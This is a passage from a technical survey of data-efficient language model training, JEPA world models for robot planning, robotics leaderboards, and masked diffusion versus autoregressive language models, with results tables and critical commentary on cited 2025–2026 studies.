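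The table gives average scores on the language tasks in 2025. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, learns both by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden tokens (masked training).

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, plain next-token training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly next-token training | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly masked training | 57.3 | 63.0 |
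| Track winner in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words beat the GPT-2 design trained on 100 million, so on these tasks the better model more than made up for having a tenth of the data. GPT-BERT kept most of its advantage when 94% of its training was next-token prediction, so masked training does not account for most of it. The network design and training settings must explain much of the rest, but the comparison can't separate their effects. The organisers also deliberately trained the GPT-2 model without refinements, which makes GPT-BERT look better than it would against a carefully tuned baseline.

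Charpentier and colleagues report that the best entries changed the training objective or the network. Ordering the text from easy to hard was the most popular idea, but it did not produce the best results. In Strict-Small, the winner on language tasks kept hiding the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. In Strict, the winning diffusion model also learned by filling in hidden tokens, but it did not match GPT-BERT. Masked training may suit small collections because it hides different tokens on each pass, giving the model a new exercise, whereas next-token training repeats the same one. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate Chinese competition held that year with 18 teams. Models that read text in both directions won all three tracks, but an ordinary left-to-right design came third overall.

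More radical changes to the network have done less well. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) replaced attention with a mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text. The resulting model, trained on 100 million words, scored 54.4 on the language tasks in the organisers' evaluation, slightly below the plain GPT-2 design, but it was better at predicting human behaviour such as reading times.

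*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 covering English, Dutch and Chinese. On the public Strict-Small leaderboard of 8 September, the top entry was by Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Qiushi Engine restated some of the training text more briefly and used the words it saved for further material. In a later stage, it hid more of the nearby clues so that the model had to use information from further back. These changes to the training recipe brought the overall score to 42.25, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The lead is narrow, and the report comes from the team that built the system.

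The abilities of the ten models that Yang and colleagues compare are much more uneven than their overall scores suggest. The models chose the grammatical sentence 67% to 73% of the time, but they scored between 36 and 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5. Models seem to learn a good deal of grammar from ten million words but almost no physical common sense, at least with these methods.

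### Getting more out of the same text

Developers with plenty of text usually train a model on most of it once or a few times. If they run short, they can repeat the text more often or train a larger model on it, but either will eventually cause overfitting, in which the model learns accidental patterns in the training text and predicts new text worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

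They took 200 million tokens of web text and trained ordinary transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then turned up weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The usual setting is 0.1, and the larger models did best at 3.2, about thirty times stronger. Loss now fell steadily with size, along the curve

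$$L=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of 3.43 on this amount of text.

Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 by training several models separately and averaging their outputs, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order, so it learns somewhat different patterns. One might learn to recognise a recipe by its list of ingredients and another by its verbs, and together they will make fewer mistakes. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already beats the limit for a single model of any size.

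| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

The first loss was measured, and the others are extrapolated from fitted curves. The standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. This gain is in addition to the benefit of repeating the text, because the standard recipe also allowed as many passes over it as were useful.

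Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single small model can keep most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A model trained on real text mixed with the output of a single model of its own size also did better than the model that generated the output, so the synthetic text did not cause model collapse.

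They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar saving each time. The fitted exponents for data were almost the same for all the recipes, between 0.23 and 0.24, so the new recipes lower the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent. A fivefold saving makes the gap to the irreducible loss about a third smaller at every amount of data. A developer's supply of human text might otherwise allow about one halving of that gap, and the saving adds a little more than half as much again on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, it covers about a seventh of a 100,000-fold gap in words between machines and people.

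This saving in data requires far more compute. If the five models each read the text 16 times, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training them took about $1.3\times10^{20}$ operations. A single pass over the same text with a model of the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommend would take about $1.2\times10^{16}$, roughly 10,000 times less. Nobody could multiply the compute by 10,000 for a training run on all the text on the web. The saving is more practical for scarce material, such as specialised mathematics or text in a language with few speakers.

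In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues worked out how to divide a limited compute budget. Several of them work at Q Labs, a company behind a public contest in training on fixed data. They found that an earlier recipe for training repeatedly on the same text eventually gave worse results with more compute, largely because it used the same settings for models of every size. Testing settings on a very large model takes too much compute, so they searched for the best settings in 110 small configurations and fitted formulas to predict the best settings for bigger runs, a method called hyperparameter transfer. By their formula, weight decay should rise by 58% when the number of passes through the text doubles and by 32% when the model doubles in size, and fall by 45% when the amount of text doubles.

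On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ operations. The new one reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much, which is a 14% reduction in perplexity from the earlier recipe's best. These tests used up to 12 times the compute of the runs used to fit the formulas, so the formulas' predictions held somewhat beyond the range of those runs. The work also confirms, in a different setup, that more compute can keep improving an ensemble's predictions after a single model has begun to overfit.

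According to Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, training a second model on 100 million tokens becomes worthwhile at about $2\times10^{19}$ operations, some 7,000 times the compute of one pass through those tokens with a model of the recommended size. Extrapolated to the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, far beyond anything they tested, the rule gives about $1.5\times10^{29}$ operations, or 300 times the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Leading developers probably have better uses for their chips at present than training ensembles on general web text.

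### Giving the network a head start

If children benefit from inherited structure, a network might benefit from learning some structure before training on language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-2-style models on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to simple rules), then on English, Dutch and Chinese text.

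Music, the grammars and the simpler automata lowered the loss most clearly. With the best starting material, a model needed only about 60% as many tokens, counting both stages, to match the final loss of a model trained only on the three languages. But scores on language tests hardly changed. Extra English text in the first stage lowered the loss much more than any of the artificial data, and was the only starting material that reliably improved the English and Dutch test results. Even random numbers lowered the loss a little, so some of the benefit may not come from structure. The artificial data used here is a weak substitute for whatever children inherit, although richer artificial data might do better.

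### What small experiments can show about large models

A small experiment can disprove a claim that something requires a huge amount of data, as BabyLM has done for basic grammar, or show that an accepted practice is wasteful, as Kim and colleagues did for weight decay. It is much less reliable for predicting which method will work best at full size. Kim and colleagues' largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, and Astra trained on at least 6,000 times as many. Tay and colleagues found that the designs that perform best in small tests can be outperformed at larger scales. A method that mainly prevents overfitting is also of little use to a developer who rarely repeats text.

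The most practical evidence so far comes from another experiment by Kim and colleagues, who continued training an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, ahead of 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Some of that advantage came from better settings. Changing the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates, raised the average score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

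Small models also lack many of the abilities that the plateau argument is about. A network that has read 100 million words cannot reliably learn from its prompt, so BabyLM can't show whether a more efficient learner would reason better or pick up new skills faster. To find out, researchers would have to train such a learner on far more data, or find a way for those abilities to emerge from less.

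Investors have begun funding attempts at larger gains. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported in January 2026 that Flapping Airplanes had raised $180 million to build systems that learn more as people do, possibly without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train nearly all neural networks. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models. That estimate is close to the ratio of words and has the same weakness as a comparison. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience. Both companies had announced goals but no results at that point. The published gains from ordinary transformers are closer to fivefold, and cutting current models' data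 a hundredfold would still leave them using about a thousand times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

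## Models that predict representations

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. He thinks machines should learn a great deal by watching the world, as people do. He proposed a system built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. The model would use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns its input into a representation, which is a list of numbers describing the input, and then predicts the representation of a missing or future part without having to predict the pixels.

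### What a JEPA can ignore

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree. The ball's path is predictable, but nobody can predict how each leaf will flutter. In a simplified version, 1,000 pixels of leaves flicker at random between black (0) and white (1), and the ball is one white pixel on a black path. If training penalises the squared error of each pixel, the best guess for a leaf pixel is grey (0.5), which gives an error of 0.25 per pixel and 250 in total. Putting the ball in the wrong place adds only 2, less than 1% of the total. A JEPA can avoid the leaves' error of 250 by leaving them out of its representation.

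Pure noise is less of a problem for pixel prediction than detail that is difficult but possible to predict, such as the texture of bark or the way light falls on a wall. The leaves add 250 to the error whatever the model does, so it can still reduce its error by learning where the ball goes. But a pixel model uses parameters and compute on predictable detail according to how much of the picture that detail covers, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

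Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the idea to video at Meta. They hid parts of each video and trained the model to minimise

$$\left\|P_\phi(\Delta,E_\theta(x))-\text{sg}\left(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\right)\right\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the full video and $x$ is the same video with patches removed. The encoder $E$ turns video into representations, and the predictor $P$ uses $\Delta$, the positions of the missing patches, to predict their representations. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual representations of the hidden patches. The symbols $\text{sg}$ and $\bar\theta$ mark steps meant to prevent a failure called collapse.

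### Collapse

An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same representation, such as a list of zeros. The loss would then be zero, but the representation would be useless. A model that has to reconstruct pixels can't collapse like this, because identical lists can't produce different videos.

V-JEPA 2 uses two methods to prevent collapse. The stop-gradient, $\text{sg}$, makes training treat the target as fixed, so the encoder can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The target also comes from a second copy of the encoder, whose parameters $\bar\theta$ slowly follow those of the first. At each update, each parameter in the copy might keep 99.9% of its old value and take 0.1% from the current encoder. These methods usually work, but the formula doesn't rule out collapse, because identical representations would still give a loss of zero. Other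 methods penalize representations whose numbers vary too little between examples or duplicate one another.

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) replaced these devices with a rule that the representations together should form an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud that is densest in the middle and spreads equally in every direction. They proved that this shape minimises the worst-case error on later tasks, which is useful when the model's future uses are unknown.

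Checking the shape of a cloud directly is hard when it has hundreds of dimensions, so their method, SIGReg, checks its shadows. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) gives the full loss, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}T(Zu_m)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$$

$Z$ contains the representations of a batch of examples, and each $u_m$ is a random direction. $Zu_m$ gives the position of every example along that direction, and $T$ measures how far the distribution of those positions is from a standard bell curve. $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, and $\lambda$ is about 0.05. If the representations collapse to a point, all the examples have the same position along every direction, and the penalty is large. If they collapse to a line, the examples have the same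 position only along directions at right angles to that line, so the method tries many directions. Balestriero and LeCun tested more than 60 network designs, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and say that the core of the method takes fewer than 50 lines of code.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the features LeJEPA models learn do not follow an isotropic Gaussian. In an isotropic Gaussian, a point's distance from the centre is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's prediction term makes the two dependent. Das and Chaudhari's alternative constrains distance and direction separately, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. LeJEPA may therefore work for reasons other than those in the theorem.

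A representation can also have the right overall shape but leave out what matters. Suppose a model learns from videos of robot arms in 1,000 kitchens. The encoder could give each kitchen its own point, arrange the points in a perfect Gaussian cloud, and ignore the arms. A kitchen barely changes from one frame to the next, so the predictions would be almost perfect too. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on DROID, a collection of real robot videos whose scenes vary between recordings. The model's plans were no better than leaving the arm still.

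The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer, from two consecutive representations, which action the robot had taken between them. The model can't do this if its encoder ignores the arm. The fix works, but the need for it shows that the freedom to ignore detail is a risk as well as an advantage, because the easiest things to predict are not always the useful ones.

### Planning with predicted representations

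To plan, a JEPA needs a predictor that takes actions into account. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues kept the trained video encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on robot recordings. This predictor predicts the next representation from the current one, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

The planner encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, imagines many sequences of actions, and gives each a score:

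$$\mathcal E(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\left\|P(a_1,\dots,a_T;s,z)-z_g\right\|_1$$

Here $z$ is the current representation, $s$ is the state of the arm, $z_g$ is the representation of the goal, and $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the actions. A lower score means the sequence should end nearer the goal.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the goal is (6, 2). Three sequences of actions would lead to (5, 0), (2, 2) and (7, 2), so their scores are 3, 4 and 1. The third has the lowest score, so it is the best so far. The planner tries variations on the best sequences and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. Replanning after each action limits the damage from a wrong prediction.

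This method can handle a new goal without further training if it is given a picture of that goal. It also relies on the distance between representations to measure progress, but two places on either side of a wall may have very similar representations even though the route between them is long.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They trained the action predictor, which has 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video. They then tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The table also gives results for Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions, and Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator that they adapted for planning and tested in one of the laboratories.

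| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos (one laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% |

Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings before Assran and colleagues trained it further on DROID. V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from about 23,000, so training V-JEPA 2 on ordinary video first seems to have greatly reduced the robot data it needed.

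The success rates are imprecise. With 20 trials, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The robot also succeeded far more often at placing the box than at the test that only required grasping it. Placing a box requires grasping it, so the two tests can't have been equally hard.

Assran and colleagues gave the robot a lot of help. For pick-and-place, they showed it a picture of the object in the gripper, then one of the object near its destination, then one of the finished task. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Without the intermediate pictures, the robot would have to plan further ahead, and predictions get less accurate with each step. LeCun's argument that errors compound in language models therefore also applies to the kind of model he favors.

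V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action. Cosmos took four minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates, so it was about 150 times slower per candidate. But Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as V-JEPA 2's action predictor, which probably explains part of the difference. Assran and colleagues also believed theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and specialists in that model might have done better.

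V-JEPA 2's returns to scale matter more to the plateau argument than its success in handling cups. Increasing the training collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by one percentage point. On a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later, enlarging the model from 300 million to 600 million parameters added 3.8 points, and enlarging it to a billion added another 1.5. Assran and colleagues call this improvement linear, but the second step added more parameters and brought less than half the gain. These measurements are too few to establish a scaling exponent, and accuracy levels off as it approaches 100%. Still, the results give no sign that predicting representations avoids diminishing returns.

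V-JEPA 2 also does not close the data gap between machines and people. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times that much video.

### The 2026 successors

Later models have mostly tried to plan faster and further ahead. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one small network to predict representations and propose actions at the same time, so the planner starts from sensible proposals instead of random ones. The planner succeeded on 89.7% of attempts at simulated tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, such as hanging up a tool, compared with 28.6% for LeWM, an earlier JEPA. They trained the network, which has about 17 million parameters, separately for each task.

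In most of these tests, the goal was a scene from only 25 steps later in a recorded run. With the goal 100 steps ahead on four tasks, LeWAM succeeded 46.2% of the time and LeWM 10.9%. Prediction may also contribute less to LeWAM's success than the headline figure suggests. Without any planning, LeWAM's proposed actions succeeded 86.7% of the time on average across four tasks, although planning added 14.7 points on one of them.

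The advantage disappeared on physical robots. LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established method that imitates demonstrations, and 26 for π0.5, a much larger general-purpose robot model. These differences could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues used LeWAM's proposed actions directly, so this test doesn't show whether planning with predicted representations works outside simulation.

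H-JEPA plans at several timescales. It first makes a coarse plan, whose stages become goals for a finer one, much as someone crossing a city chooses which districts to pass through before choosing streets. With four possible moves at each of 12 steps, there are about 17 million possible sequences. Planning four coarse stages with four options each, and then the three moves within each stage separately, reduces the number to consider to 512. This helps only if the robot can carry out the coarse plan.

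Each level also has its own representation. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. Losing the pose makes it easier to judge the distance to a faraway goal. The single-level model succeeded 18% of the time, and three levels raised this to 73% with less computation. A fourth level lowered it to 63%. On a block-pushing task, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top one. With video of real robots, Zhang, Terver and colleagues have only compared H-JEPA's planned arm movements with the recorded ones. They say the next step is to test it on a physical robot.

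*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares plans using fewer predictions. An ordinary planner predicts every intermediate state of every candidate plan. Fast-JEPA predicts some intermediate states to draft one plan, then predicts only the final state of each alternative. With 100 candidates, five rounds and five steps per plan, this reduces the number of predictions from 2,505 to 505.

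Fast-JEPA succeeded 96.5% of the time across four simulated tasks and took about 11 milliseconds to plan. A method that chooses actions without searching through plans scored 96.3%, so these tasks are too easy to show whether search improves success. When the target or the surroundings changed during a task, Fast-JEPA's success rate fell to 73.8%.

All four tasks are simple: pushing a T-shaped block into position, moving a jointed arm to a target, moving a cube, and steering through a doorway between two rooms. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar drop on a wider set of simulated tasks. A model trained on 20 of them succeeded 95.2% of the time in clean scenes but only 56.5% in randomised ones. Training it on 50 tasks lowered its success on the original 20 in randomised scenes to 49.9%, though a bigger network might have benefited from the variety.

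### World models that generate pixels

Generative models can also predict the world, though the survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a shift from generative to predictive learning. Google DeepMind's Genie models, for example, generate scenes that respond as a user moves through them. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates up to a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses.

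Atlas can turn one photograph of a garden into an aerial view, but it gets only the garden right and invents the houses around it. If it is also given photographs of the houses, it draws them correctly. World Labs also says that a scene stays the same however the camera moves through it. This would be hard to do without some internal description of the scene's layout, so learning to generate pixels evidently doesn't stop a model from learning structure. But World Labs chose the examples itself, and the claim that the model keeps improving with more compute is also the company's own.

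These models are evidence against the claim that generation can't produce a useful world model. They are weaker evidence on whether generation wastes effort, which is the more important part of LeCun's case. A plausible invented house is fine in a film, but a robot that plans a route through an invented doorway will run into a wall. Cosmos is also good at video but, at least as Assran and colleagues used it, poor at choosing actions.

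Generators have an advantage when several futures are possible. Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces one unit to the left or right with equal probability. A predictor trained to minimize squared error will predict the middle, where the ball never ends up. A generator can produce both outcomes, so a planner can prepare for each. A JEPA could also sample several possible representations, but the predictors in H-JEPA and Fast-JEPA give a single answer for each sequence of actions.

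The two approaches are also converging. PAN 2, an open-source model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, predicts how an internal representation will change and then turns the result into video. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, this makes it possible to check the predictions against what really happens. Cosmos also works on compressed representations before producing pixels. The approaches still differ in whether a representation must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture. This requirement protects against collapse, but a planner may not need all that detail.

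A developer can also use generation in training and skip it afterwards. Fu and colleagues describe Fast-WAM, a robot model that learns partly by generating video but does not generate any when it acts. If this works well, faster planning is no longer a strong reason to prefer JEPAs.

### Robots doing ordinary work

The main rivals to planning in robotics are vision-language-action models, such as π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026) announced PhAIL, a public leaderboard for these models. Its first task is to move items one at a time from one container to another, one of the most common warehouse jobs. Positronic Robotics' *How Do You Know If a Robot Is Getting Better?* lists an early result in which the best model worked at 5% of human speed.

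Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the systems in the early tests, including some from Nvidia and Hugging Face, were slower and less reliable than human operators. The modest results of JEPAs on physical tasks therefore don't mean that competing systems have solved the problem.

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, criticises the usual way of comparing robots because most studies count successes in 25 trials or fewer per condition and give no margin of error, so they can't reliably separate models of similar ability. The same criticism applies to V-JEPA 2's scores, which come from ten trials per laboratory. Arkhangelskiy is right about the statistics, though he has an interest in people adopting his test because he founded Positronic, which sells tools for developing robots.

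Leaderboards have their own weaknesses. itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes suspected manipulation of RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models. Some teams volunteered as judges but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The PhAIL leaderboard makes such cheating harder by publishing a recording of every run. But it started with one task on one type of arm, so a robot that excelled at it might still be unable to fold a shirt.

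### AMI Labs and the case against it

LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. In a July 2026 talk covered in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. AMI is trying to build systems that understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

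H-JEPA is the clearest example of AMI's published research. All five authors, including LeCun, list the company as an affiliation, and the work also involved New York University, Brown University and the French institute INRIA. H-JEPA improves on earlier JEPAs in simulation and offers a plausible way to plan over longer periods, but it is very limited evidence for LeCun's larger claim.

Heikkilä and Heaven (2022) wrote in *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI* that LeCun's original plan raised as many questions as it answered. Researchers have since answered some of the technical questions, such as how to prevent collapse and how to plan with predicted representations. But a sceptic can still object that none of these systems has shown general ability. LeWAM needs separate training for each task, and V-JEPA 2 had to be combined with a language model to answer questions about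 videos. No result described here shows a JEPA learning mathematics, following a long argument or learning an unfamiliar job.

Language models have meanwhile done some of what LeCun's argument suggests they would struggle to do. GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which required it to find out what its actions did and plan accordingly. This makes it harder to argue that a system built on language can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works. However, the games have simple grids and fixed rules, so doing well on them doesn't show that a model could handle a real kitchen.

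In LeCun's defence, most JEPAs so far have been tiny. LeWAM has 17 million parameters, which is less than a fiftieth as many as V-JEPA 2's encoder and would be too few to judge language models by. With a billion dollars, AMI can test whether the idea works at a larger scale. A fair test would be to train a JEPA and a pixel generator on the same video with the same compute, increase both budgets several times, and compare how quickly each improved at unfamiliar physical tasks. If the JEPA's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, that would be strong evidence against the fourth premise of the plateau argument, while a constant advantage would be weaker evidence.

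## Diffusion and energy-based language models

Some researchers keep the transformer and change what the model is trained to do. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks anywhere in a text. An energy-based model learns to score how well a proposed answer fits its context. All three are generative models, so comparing them tests the training objective more than the network design.

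### How masked diffusion works

Image generators learn to remove noise from pictures. For text, the "noise" usually consists of blanks. In the version that Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, each training step picks a random share $r$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model then has to restore the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is

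$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde x)\right]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the text with blanks, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over random choices of $r$ and the blanks. A text with few blanks has few terms in the sum, and dividing by $r$ makes up for that.

Suppose the training text is "the kettle began to boil", with one token per word. An autoregressive model gets five exercises from it, one for each word, and gets the same five every time it reads the sentence. A diffusion model can get any of these, among others:

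| Visible text | Words to restore |
|---|---|
| the kettle began to ____ | boil |
| the ____ began to boil | kettle |
| ____ kettle ____ to boil | the, began |
| the ____ ____ ____ boil | kettle, began, to |

Each word in a five-word sentence can be visible or hidden, which gives $2^5=32$ patterns, or 31 without the one that hides nothing. A passage of 2,048 tokens has about $10^{616}$ patterns. Many of them provide much the same training, as Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, but a diffusion model will almost never be trained on the same one twice. Memorising the passage therefore helps the model less, which is an advantage when a developer has little text and must repeat it. But a diffusion model is trained to predict only about half of the tokens in each pass, whereas an autoregressive model is trained to predict all of them.

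To generate text, the model starts with only blanks. Suppose it has to produce eight tokens in four rounds. In the first round it predicts all eight, keeps each prediction with a probability of 1/4, and turns the rest back into blanks. In the second round it predicts the remaining blanks again, using any tokens it has kept, and keeps each new prediction with a probability of 1/3. That probability rises to 1/2 in the third round and 1 in the fourth. On average the model adds two tokens per round, and in the basic method it never changes a token it has kept.

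Using fewer rounds is faster but riskier, because the model chooses the tokens within a round independently. If the text so far is "the ____ began to ____", both "kettle … whistle" and "dog … bark" fit, but a model that fills both blanks at once may write "the kettle began to bark".

Ni and colleagues estimate that one round of diffusion takes about as much computation as an autoregressive model needs for the whole text, because an autoregressive model can store its earlier work and process each token only once. Four rounds would then take about four times the computation, but they may still finish sooner because a graphics processor can handle all the positions in a round at once. With one round per token, the diffusion model uses 16 times as much computation as the autoregressive model for 16 tokens and 4,700 times as much for 4,096.

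### Results on repeated text

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text. Both kinds used the same transformer architecture, except that the diffusion models could also attend to later tokens. After one pass through 100 million tokens, with model size set by scaling laws, diffusion had a much higher loss than autoregression, 10.65 against 7.07. When the data was repeated many times, diffusion achieved the lower loss. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, and more passes made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting.

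They describe the value of repetition with the formula

$$D'=U+UR^*\left(1-e^{-(k-1)/R^*}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $k$ is the number of passes, and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. A higher $R^*$ means that repeated text keeps its value for longer. They estimated $R^*$ at about 31 for autoregressive models and 500 for diffusion models. A hundred passes through a text are then worth about 31 times as much fresh text to an autoregressive model, and 91 times as much to a diffusion model.

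Diffusion models need a great deal of compute to overtake autoregressive ones. According to the paper's fitted curve, the compute required grows as $U^{2.174}$, where $U$ is the amount of unique text, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the compute. For 100 million tokens, the crossover comes at roughly $5\times10^{19}$ operations, about 16,000 times the compute of a single pass over the text with a model of the recommended size. If the curve held at much larger scales, a developer with the compute of Grok 4's training run ($5\times10^{26}$ operations) should prefer diffusion only with less than about 170 billion tokens of unique text, or about 1% of Llama 3's training data.

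Results from Ni and colleagues suggest that the crossover may come much sooner. They trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, varying the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. With 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones on test questions. With more unique tokens, the crossover came later or did not happen during the run. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion, so they claim that diffusion models need a third as much unique data. They also trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens repeated 96 times, and the smallest diffusion model beat every autoregressive one.

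Their largest runs used 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code, repeated about 150 times. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained with the same settings. The diffusion model moved ahead early on one pair of programming tests but only near the end on another pair. The whole run took about $1.5\times10^{22}$ operations, while the curve fitted by Prabhudesai and colleagues puts the crossover for that much text at about $10^{24}$. Code may differ from web text, and the curve describes loss, not test scores, but a disagreement this large is a good reason not to rely on the curve far outside the range it was fitted to.

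Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs more than 100 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach its best performance. In one run, they trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on the same billion tokens 480 times. It answered 56% of questions correctly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 33% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The autoregressive scores were 41% and 29%.

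### Whether the advantage survives better baselines

Both teams used training settings that other researchers had tuned for autoregressive models, and both thought this put diffusion at a disadvantage. But those settings included a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found to be far too weak for an autoregressive model trained repeatedly on the same text. The comparison may therefore have favored diffusion instead.

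Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens of web text and weight decay 8 to 16 times stronger. The table gives the losses at three model sizes.

| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
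| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

With weak weight decay, diffusion models outperform autoregressive models at every size, as the earlier studies reported. Strong weight decay improves both, but it improves the autoregressive models more, so they end up slightly ahead. The autoregressive models also needed only 16 to 32 passes through the text, while Xu and colleagues allowed the diffusion models 500 to 800.

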